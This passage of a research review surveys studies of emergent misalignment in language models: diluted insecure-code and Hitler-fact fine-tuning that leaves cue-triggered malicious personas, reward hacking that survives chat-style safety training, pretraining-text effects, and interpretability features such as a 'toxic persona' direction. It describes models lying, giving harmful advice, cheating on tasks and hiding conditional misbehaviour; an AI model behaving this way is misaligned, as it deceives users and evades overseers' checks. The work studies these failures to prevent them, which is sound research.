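Even when insecure code was diluted to 5% of the training data, the models still showed some misalignment when the cue was present, and Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the cue, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to programming, much like models trained only on insecure code. On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell as the share rose. This pattern held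 up when the researchers trained more models, and a simple contest between good and bad evidence would not produce it.

Training afterward on 10,000 good examples worked much better than the paper's general warning suggests. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about ten of the 2,400 that the researchers collected by asking eight questions a hundred times each in three training runs. That rate is ten times higher than without the cue, but the comparison is between about ten answers and one. In the original experiments on insecure code, a coding context had raised GPT-4o's misalignment from 20% to 65%. Compared with those rates, the good examples removed nearly all of the misalignment, including the conditional misalignment.

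Later good training was less effective in a more realistic case. Dubiński and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had become misaligned through reward hacking. Misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model used tools to carry out a task as an agent. The safety training used chat-like prompts, so it may not have covered the situations in which the model had learned to cheat.

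### Characters behind an inoculation prompt

Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The resulting models passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt asked for honesty or truth-seeking, and especially when one encouraged them to be politically incorrect. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

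Another experiment mixed 90 personal questions into 3,000 ordinary training examples. The answers to the 90 questions matched the life of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, and the questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question came in that format. Inoculation, which added a system prompt about playing an unexpected role to the training data, nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs.

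But when the researchers put the same system prompt back in the test and kept the unusual format, the nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Prompts with a similar meaning could also trigger the character, as could a prompt that forbade unexpected roles or one that only shared a few words with the original. Results varied widely between runs, with one prompt producing the name 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others.

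The models seem to have learned a second character that appears only with a cue, though perhaps a shallow one. With the inoculation prompt, they gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 13% of the time, compared with 6% without it. A model that fully imitated Hitler would presumably give misaligned answers more often, even if some of the questions offer little opportunity to do so. Claiming to be Hitler seems only loosely connected to behaving as we would expect Hitler to behave.

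Two changes to the training weakened the cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. With that prompt restored, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning usually gave an innocent motive, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer. It explains only part of the drop, however, because empty reasoning markers alone lowered the rate to 6.3%.

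### How a trait gets tied to a cue

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, explain in general terms how good data can help create a cue. They fine-tuned a small open model on examples of reward hacking that all had an inoculation prompt. Tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. When clean examples with a normal system prompt made up four fifths of the data, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 16%. The rate with a normal prompt did not change.

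Their explanation is a simple regression, which works out how much of a trait to attribute to each thing that accompanies it. In a stripped-down version,

$$\text{strength of the trait}=a\cdot\text{task}+b\cdot\text{cue}$$

where "task" and "cue" equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. In the bad data the two always occur together, so the examples fix only the sum a + b. Regularization, a preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, puts most of the weight on the task. A test on some other subject then shows little of the trait even with the cue, because only b counts there. Clean examples contain the task without the cue or the trait, which forces a toward zero. The cue now has to account for the whole trait and brings it out on other subjects.

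The same reasoning may explain why diluting the bad data left much more bad behavior than training on good data afterward. In a mixed dataset, the model has to keep producing insecure code for some prompts and good answers for others, so it learns to tell the prompts apart. Later training on only good examples doesn't reward keeping the bad behavior. GPT-4o's rate with the Python cue was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of a mixed dataset. It was 0.41% when 10,000 good examples followed 6,000 bad ones, even though bad examples made up over a third of that data.

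A regression doesn't require personas. Clarke and colleagues saw the effect with mislabeled data in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and has no personas. Their account explains why any trait can become attached to a cue, but not why the trait attached to the Python format includes bad advice and extreme opinions as well as insecure code. Persona switching offers an explanation of that breadth.

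Conditional misalignment also requires a change to the mixture-of-characters formula, which gives each character one weight w_k for all prompts. A model that switches from kind to malicious when the Python format is present needs weights that depend on the prompt, w_k(x). Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar when they write of "conditional personas". The revision is reasonable, since which character a base model produces already depends on context. But the theory then loses much of its predictive power, because it no longer determines in advance how far a change of character will spread.

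Whether re-alignment switches a model back or suppresses something therefore depends on how the good data was introduced. After dilution or inoculation, a second pattern of behavior remains, and a cue can bring it out. When good training follows bad, the results better fit a return to something close to the original Assistant, apart from the leftover habits. Suppression is still hard to rule out, because nobody can test every cue.

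### Making good behavior broad and durable

Good examples can repair a damaged model. They might also give a sound model a character that spreads to new situations and resists later bad training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They generated conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one conversation, a user can't find a study of turmeric the assistant cited earlier. The assistant should withdraw the claim and offer only what the user can check.

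The researchers replaced 5% of the data in a realistic reinforcement learning run with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

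In another run, where all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although its gain on a general misalignment test was too small to be significant. Good behavior in one domain can therefore spread to others, as bad behavior does in emergent misalignment.

As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, while the original rewards significantly improved results on seven. The subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. Greater caution explains some of them, because the trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. But on questions that both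 models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They present the work as a test of whether good behavior depends on broad traits of the model, an idea they connect with the persona selection model. Their survey of earlier OpenAI models gives this idea only modest support. Across models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.11, which is weak but more than chance would produce. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation. If one character determined a model's behavior on all these tests, the scores should be much more strongly correlated.

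The trained model was also harder to prompt into bad behavior. A system prompt describing a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt describing a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the model less responsive to assigned roles in general.

Finally, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how much this lowered the models' scores, which range from 0 to 1.

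| Test | Fall without prior reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model trained for beneficial traits learned to give bad medical advice nearly as well as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less. This is close to what a developer would want from a durable character. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that the protection could come from either the beneficial traits or the large amount of training that came with them. A third model given ordinary reinforcement learning would have separated these explanations.

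Jagadeesh and colleagues take the results as early evidence that personas can be more or less deeply entrenched. On a strict Bayesian account, however, entrenchment should provide little protection. In the worked example, if a malicious character were a thousand times rarer, two more bad answers would make up the difference. The observed protection seems too large for this account, and would be easier to explain if long training changed how the Assistant responds to new examples, or made it able to give bad medical advice without any wider change.

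Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more after training on insecure code, perhaps partly because they had more room to decline. It is also largely unknown how well good training holds up under heavy use. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* covers attempts to fix ten alignment failures with further training, but the project did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

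### Whether restoring is as cheap as corrupting

It is misleading to compare the 120 good examples with the 6,000 bad ones whose effect they mostly undid. Nobody had looked for the smallest number of insecure programs that would make GPT-4o misaligned, and Paulo and colleagues got the full effect in a smaller model with 295 pieces of bad career advice. Batch sizes also differ. Wang and colleagues normally used batches of 64, in which 6,000 examples make about 94 updates of the weights, while re-alignment took about 30 updates with batches of four. Re-alignment therefore used a fiftieth as many examples but about a third as many updates.

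The misaligned model also had less bad behavior to correct, since only 17.7% of its answers were misaligned when re-alignment began. A model that was malicious in nearly every answer might need many more good examples.

The order of the training examples also matters, although under strict Bayesian updating it would not. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, one secure program seemed to offset about three insecure ones, compared with about fifty when the secure code came afterward. Gradient descent tends to give more weight to the most recent training data. That alone could make restoring good behavior seem to take little data, and it would make a second round of corruption seem to take little data too.

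A fair comparison would train one model in both directions with the same batch size and learning rate, and count the updates needed to move its behavior halfway in each direction. It would also test the model with and without cues, and use a separate run on neutral text to measure plain forgetting. The researchers could then train the restored model on the bad examples again and measure how quickly it relapses. If it relapsed no faster than the original model first turned bad, re-alignment had probably undone the change. A much faster relapse would suggest that the malicious behavior had stayed in the network, as it had in Kane and colleagues' models with hidden bad habits.

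## Evidence on whether the characters come from pretraining text

Persona switching requires that the model had learned the new character before fine-tuning began. Most experiments on emergent misalignment do not establish this, because their training data contained bad behavior, and a model could in principle have learned a malicious character from it during fine-tuning. For better evidence, some researchers fine-tune models on data too innocent to teach the traits that appear afterward. Others search web text for the likely origin of those traits, or change the pretraining text and measure the effect on the model.

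### Ninety harmless facts about Hitler

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which small, harmless datasets changed a model's identity. One dataset contained only 90 personal facts about Adolf Hitler, like those in the previous section. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that they had carefully kept politics out of the data. After fine-tuning, the model said its name was Adolf Hitler and gave the name of Hitler's mother when asked for its own mother's name. When asked about politics and its plans in life, it talked about reclaiming territory for Germany.

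Each of these facts is true of many people, but few people match all of them. Suppose half of all people would give the same answer as Hitler to each question. Each independent answer then halves the number of people who fit, so 33 are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Real answers aren't fully independent, since people who like one German composer often like another, but 90 answers are more than enough to allow for that.

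The 90 answers contain nothing about Hitler's politics, so they could not have taught the model to connect a taste for Wagner with a plan to expand Germany. The model must have learned that connection earlier, almost certainly from the large amount of text about Hitler in its pretraining data. Post-training is an unlikely source because it consists mostly of conversations with a helpful assistant. This is the clearest case in which malice came from pretraining and fine-tuning only selected it.

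Evans says the team got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear far less often in internet text than Hitler does. The method therefore doesn't depend on one extremely famous figure. An invented person would be a good further control. If 90 facts that fit nobody also gave the model political opinions, those opinions could not have come from text about the invented person.

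### Knowing about a character and being one

A model can store many facts about Hitler without having a Hitler character that fine-tuning could activate. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) examined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Hitler facts in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. When they asked it who it was, it often gave an answer like "The chancellor of Germany", but it was equally likely to answer Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?"

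A consistent Hitler character would not mistake a stranger for himself. Graham and colleagues conclude that the model has no coherent Hitler persona and tends to bring up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context. The original identity test could not have revealed this, because all five questions were about the model's own name, parents' names, birthplace and doctor. Li and colleagues' similarity account easily explains the confusion, since "Who am I?" closely resembles the questions in the training data. The experiments with cues in the previous section also suggested a shallow character.

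Graham and colleagues also measured consistency more generally. They put 175 short, clear questions to each model 20 times, and a second model sorted each set of answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction p_k of the answers falls into group k, the spread is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. It is 1 when all the answers are compatible and 2 when they split evenly between two incompatible positions. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Narrow fine-tuning raised H by 0.10 to 0.85, which multiplies the effective number of positions by between 1.1 and 2.3. Asked 20 times to describe itself, a model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

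These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single, complete character stored in the model. They are less of a problem for the formal version of the persona selection model, which treats the Assistant as a spread of hypotheses, so each answer may come from a different one. General damage may also be part of the explanation, because the model trained on insecure code lost 16 points on a test of school math. But most of the other fine-tuned models lost nothing on that test. A spread of hypotheses also does not explain the answers in which the user is Hitler.

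### Old names for birds

In the bird-name experiment, the training data pointed to a period instead of a person, and the model came to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a kind of bird with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". Marks and colleagues explain that someone who uses such names probably lives in that century, so the training makes it more likely that the Assistant does too. Here too, the list of birds contains none of the views or facts that the model expressed after training.

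The model's answer that the United States has 38 states suggests that it was not imitating any particular writer. The country had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889, and it had 26 when Audubon's book came out. The fine-tuning data suggested the 1830s, but the answer fits a period half a century later, as though the model had combined text from different decades into a general nineteenth-century speaker. A single answer can't establish this, but dating more of the model's statements would be an easy way to check.

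Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small open models and found a much weaker effect. After training on 600 examples with archaic bird names, the models gave answers that sounded like the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 examples with modern names from the same book, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". The requests in the archaic examples all came from a user called Michael, and those in the new examples came from users with other names. The rate of nineteenth-century answers for Michael rose to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed low for other users.

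The modern names contain no information about nineteenth-century life, so these small models must also have learned before fine-tuning what the archaic names imply. A model's failure to produce a new character is therefore poor evidence that it lacks that character. In the smaller models, training on the archaic names alone apparently changed only how the Assistant names birds.

### Tracing features to web pages

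Evans uses the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment. An assistant that is malicious when writing Python and kind in everything else would be a very strange personality, and the pretraining text would hardly contain one. A generally bad assistant is more probable, so training on insecure code tends to produce that instead. The argument is plausible but needs evidence, because biographies and novels contain plenty of people who behave badly at work and well at home.

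In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the bad characters in web text. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. They then identified features that this fine-tuning had amplified and that made a well-behaved model misaligned when steered upward.

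The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers instead used one million web documents from an open pretraining collection, in equal numbers from 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they averaged its activity over all the words in each document and studied the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

The material was similar for all four models. Many of the documents described dark villains, often in role-play or on fan sites about fictional characters. Others dealt with domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and stories of vigilantes who present harm as self-defense. Features related to sarcasm were active on documents with a mocking tone on various subjects. Most of the top documents were blogs, opinion pieces on political or moral topics, and descriptions of fictional characters. Pornography activated the features rarely, but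 strongly when it did.

A villain from a fan site is a character, but a mocking tone is a style that thousands of different writers share. If fine-tuning amplifies a villain feature, a sarcasm feature and several others together, the result might look like a new person who appears nowhere in the pretraining text. Three features in the Gemma 2 model produced three different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt, from demands for worship to strict rules for how men and women should behave. This seems to fit the idea that the model learned separate traits better than the idea that it learned complete characters.

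The method also partly guarantees its result. The researchers chose features by hand, using descriptions that mention manipulation, harmful content and the like. Such descriptions normally come from the text on which a feature is most active, so a feature with a villainous description would be expected to be active on stories about villains. The steering tests did screen out most of the chosen features. Only about a fifth caused misalignment, though randomly chosen features almost never did. But the search can't show that training on text about villains created the features, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't know whether any of these documents were in the models' pretraining data.

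### Whether human-written text is enough

If the models learned their bad characters from villain stories, training them on more of these stories might bring those characters out. To test this, Vetter and colleagues took the documents that most strongly activated one feature in each of three models. They wrote a matching user request for each document and kept the 1,000 pairs that a grader rated highest. In one version, a language model cleaned up the formatting but kept the human author's content and tone. In another, the language model used the document only as inspiration for a new request and answer.

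The table gives misalignment rates for the two Gemma models. Every training run used the same learning rate. The last row shows the effect of training on 5,400 examples of harmful medical advice written by a language model.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents about villains and similar subjects | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| New answers inspired by those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
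| New answers inspired by random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Harmful medical advice | 27.5% | 35.0% |

Training on the human-written documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent. A lower learning rate kept the models more coherent but also led to fewer misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written web text does not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even when it is about the right subject.

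The numbers support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because the rates count incoherent answers in the total. Among coherent answers, the human-written documents produced about 9% misaligned answers in Gemma 2 and 7% in Gemma 3, compared with 7% and 12% for the new answers. But random human-written documents also led to few misaligned and many incoherent answers, so the villains probably weren't responsible for much of the effect. The experiment with chemistry answers from a public forum, described earlier, did produce broad misalignment from human writing, but there too the best answers had some of the same effect as the worst. So far, no experiment with human-written data has clearly shown that bad content alone makes a model malicious.

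The random documents in the third row help separate the effect of subject from that of format. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the misalignment to the chosen content. That is true of Gemma 3, where random documents produced less than half as much misalignment as the chosen ones. In Gemma 2 they produced 60% as much, so most of the effect came from something other than the chosen content, perhaps the way language models write.

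Persona switching can explain why the human-written documents failed. A fan site's page about a villain is evidence that its author enjoys fiction, and an account of abuse usually comes from the victim. Neither suggests that the Assistant is cruel, whereas an answer in which the Assistant itself speaks like the villain does. Vetter and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning attaches a persona formed in pretraining to the role of the Assistant. A simpler explanation is that instruction-tuned models are trained on requests and answers, and training them on pages of web text may just disrupt what they do. Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote in a villain's voice would distinguish between these explanations, but Vetter and colleagues leave that test to future work.

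### Stories about AI

A model trained on text that describes AI systems may apply those descriptions to itself. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Text about a character can therefore change how a model plays that character, at least when the prompt explicitly tells the model to play it.

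In another reported case, someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. A machine that destroys the world to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to imagine post-training that would reward such a goal. The case is therefore evidence that the model got its idea of a sinister AI from pretraining text. It is little evidence of how the Assistant normally behaves, because the opening line practically invited a sinister secret.

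Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* because they changed the pretraining text itself. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model got ordinary text. The second got the text left after a filter removed documents about AI and about evil nonhuman minds, which made up 9.3% of the main training text. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

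Each of the test's 4,174 scenarios offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own. The researchers tried both orders of the two actions and several wordings. The models had not yet had any post-training, so a short prompt told them to answer as an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

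| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Because only the text differed, these results show that pretraining text about AI changes what a model predicts an AI assistant will do. Matching documents to features cannot show causation. In terms of the mixture of characters, the text changes how much weight each character has when post-training starts.

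However, stories of good behavior had a large effect that carried over to situations they did not cover, while stories of bad behavior added only six percentage points in the situations they covered and nothing elsewhere. One reason may be that ordinary web text already contains many descriptions of dangerous AIs, so adding 1% more makes little difference.

The average scores also do not show that ordinary pretraining creates a villain. With two options, a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose it 51% of the time, and the ordinary model was not far from 50%. Strong preferences in different scenarios might have canceled out, but the averages could equally mean that the ordinary model had no firm idea of how an AI assistant behaves, and that stories of good behavior gave it one.

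The covered scenarios also provide less direct evidence, because each had about 2,800 documents on each side, so the model had read thousands of accounts of what an AI did in much the same position. The results for the other scenarios are more convincing, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same style.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on more than two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. A character from pretraining, in this case a good one, can therefore persist through a great deal of later training.

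The model trained on extra stories of bad AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. This counts against a simple account in which post-training leaves a villain stored in the model, because a villain who had appeared in billions more tokens of text should have been more prominent afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target. That fits the persona account if the extra stories gave the model a clearer picture of the villain, making it easier for post-training to steer the model away from him, but nobody would have been sure of this in advance.

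Stories about AI also worked well when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of training. Developers could therefore try the method without starting again, but the result makes the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning less clear. A trait learned that late need not depend on a character learned gradually from all of human writing. These rates also come from models without any narrow training on bad behavior. They show that pretraining text influences the Assistant's default behavior, which makes it more plausible that fine-tuning draws on characters from that text but does not prove it.

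### A model that stops at 1930

If malicious assistants come from stories about malicious AI and accounts of chatbots that users have talked into misbehaving, a model whose training text contains neither should be hard to make malicious by fine-tuning. The nearest thing to such a model is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931: books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because works from those years are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a twin with the same architecture on modern web text, so the two can be compared.

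According to secondhand reports from October 2026, Talkie can also become broadly misaligned, but only when the fine-tuning data suits its period. If this is right, broad misalignment does not require modern descriptions of AI. The newspapers, novels and trial records of 1930 describe many poisoners, swindlers and tyrants, and a model could apply what it has learned about them to whatever role it is playing.

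The need for suitable data also fits the persona account. Insecure code suggests a malicious programmer only to a reader who knows what the code does and what an honest programmer would have written. A model that has read nothing about digital computers could infer almost nothing about the programmer from the same code.

However, the result would be the same if the models simply didn't understand the code. Levine and colleagues gave a Python test with some sample programs to their models trained on old text. The only correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the samples, and the best one differed from the sample by one character. A model that can barely write code may not learn the difference between secure and insecure code, in which case no theory predicts that anything will spread.

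Talkie is also not completely isolated from the present. When asked about 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws, so some later text had slipped through the filter. The chat version has more modern influence than the base model because the team used feedback from modern AI in reinforcement learning, although it avoided modern chat transcripts. The team acknowledges, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that this feedback inevitably makes the model's behavior anachronistic. After that training, a smaller version wrote in listicles. The chat model may therefore have learned some of how to be an assistant from a modern one. Even text from before 1931 includes artificial beings that turn on their makers, as in *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity.

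The twin would allow a sharper test, using advice that was respectable in 1930 but is plainly dangerous now. In the 1920s, companies sold radium water as a tonic, and a careful, well-meaning adviser might have recommended it. An adviser who recommends it today is probably ignorant or wishes the patient harm. If training works by what an example implies about its author, a few thousand such answers should make the modern twin malicious and leave Talkie as polite as before. If only the similarity between training and test prompts matters, the two models should differ much less.

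## What changes inside the model

If fine-tuning causes persona switching by bringing out a character the model had already learned, the features that represent this character should exist before fine-tuning and become more active after it. Several groups have tested this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, and some have also added or removed such features to see whether the behavior changes.

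### Comparing a model before and after

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In the notation of *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, an encoder turns the activity h into strengths z_k, most of which are zero. A decoder then adds up the corresponding directions d_k:

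$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

Here b is a constant. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts where it is strongest.

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activity from a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They ran the original GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on the 44 test questions and recorded the average strength of every feature. They ranked the features by their average increase in strength across nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and kept the top 1,000.

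A feature's activation can rise without being related to the bad behavior, so the researchers next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features in turn and graded the answers. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models made those models behave better. This is a useful second test because the first selected features mainly for their ability to cause misalignment.

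The method can't rule out that fine-tuning also created new features. The dictionary came from pretraining text and stayed fixed, so it could describe changes only in terms of existing features. Wang and colleagues expect the model's representations to stay much the same during short fine-tuning, and suggest that longer training might require other tools.

### The toxic persona feature

One of the ten features controlled misalignment more strongly than the others. In pretraining text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues therefore called it the "toxic persona" feature.

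The increase in this feature's activation after fine-tuning perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the set the researchers examined, even when measured on a single test question. That set included the nine models they had used to rank the features, so models trained by someone else on other data would be a harder test. Vetter and colleagues later found a similar pattern in four open models, where fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

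The toxic persona feature also became more active before any misbehavior showed up in tests. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or wrong health advice, the feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but showed 0% misalignment on the main questions. The feature may be able to rise a little without affecting behavior, or the questions may have missed some misalignment, as the standard questions did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with diluted insecure code.

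The other nine features relate to various kinds of writing rather than a single villain. Several involve sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, sarcastic remarks in fiction and descriptions of what not to do. Others involve understatement, scathing reviews, conflict in fan fiction and first-person narration. These features are more alike than random ones, but they are distinct and have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering with a satire feature did reduce its accuracy.

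The training data affected which features became more active. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, which fits the satirical answers those models gave, and training on subtly wrong advice strengthened the feature for understatement. But no fine-tuned model had the same mix of bad behaviors as GPT-4o steered with any single feature.

Wang and colleagues explain their results in terms of personas. A misaligned persona makes the bad training answers more probable, so strengthening it reduces the training error but also brings out the persona's other habits. The mixed results are consistent with this explanation if fine-tuning strengthens several personas at once. They are equally consistent with the model learning separate traits instead of whole characters, as some of Vetter and colleagues' results suggested.

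### Features that become weaker

OpenAI's follow-up used the same autoencoder to look for features that had become less active in the misaligned models. Among the 1,000 that fell most, the ten best at re-aligning these models mostly had to do with answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. (One exception was a feature for sad news, which is most active on death notices and expressions of remorse.)

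The feature that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the best at restoring good behavior. With it added back, every misaligned model gave fewer than 1% misaligned answers and fewer than 1% incoherent ones. On web pages, it is most active on instructional text in a tone much like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature. Steering toward it produces clear, practical advice, while steering away from it makes answers whimsical and abstract.

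Bad training therefore seems to weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen others, and OpenAI speculates that every change of persona works this way. The success of restoring the feature is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because a strong push toward sober, practical explanation would probably suppress malicious answers whatever had caused them.

### Directions for traits

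A sparse autoencoder's features come without names. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) instead began with a trait and looked for its direction, which they called a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method. Researchers give the model one set of prompts that bring out a trait such as evil and another set that suppress it. A second model grades the answers, and the researchers keep the coherent ones that show the intended behavior. The persona vector is the difference between the average activity on the two sets of answers:

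$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Steering a model with a trait's vector v strengthens that trait. According to Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also showed that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors, and argued that these shifts can explain emergent misalignment.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of these vectors in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do with, for example, a neighbor's lost wallet. They extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early copies still steered the finished chat model, which had since gone through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

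The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so the early vectors were rough versions of the later ones.

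This is strong evidence that the model learns a direction for evil behavior in pretraining and that the direction remains usable after post-training. It is less clear whether the direction is a persona, because a model could represent cruelty in general without storing any particular cruel person. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and they don't try to settle what it means.

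Su, Zhou and colleagues (*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained two small open models on answers written in an openly evil character. This produced far more misalignment than training on ordinary wrong advice, which had almost no effect in these models. They also found related character representations active when models misbehaved after fine-tuning, a trigger phrase or a jailbreak. But the training answers already displayed the evil character, so the model had less to infer. The researchers also did not remove the representations to see whether the misbehavior stopped, so the internal evidence shows only an association.

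### The Assistant Axis

Fine-tuning may move a model away from the Assistant, which is one of many characters the model can play. To locate the Assistant among them, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from editors and consultants to ghosts and oracles, in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They collected 1,200 answers for each role by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. They averaged the model's activity over the answers that fit the role, then looked for the directions along which the averages differed most.

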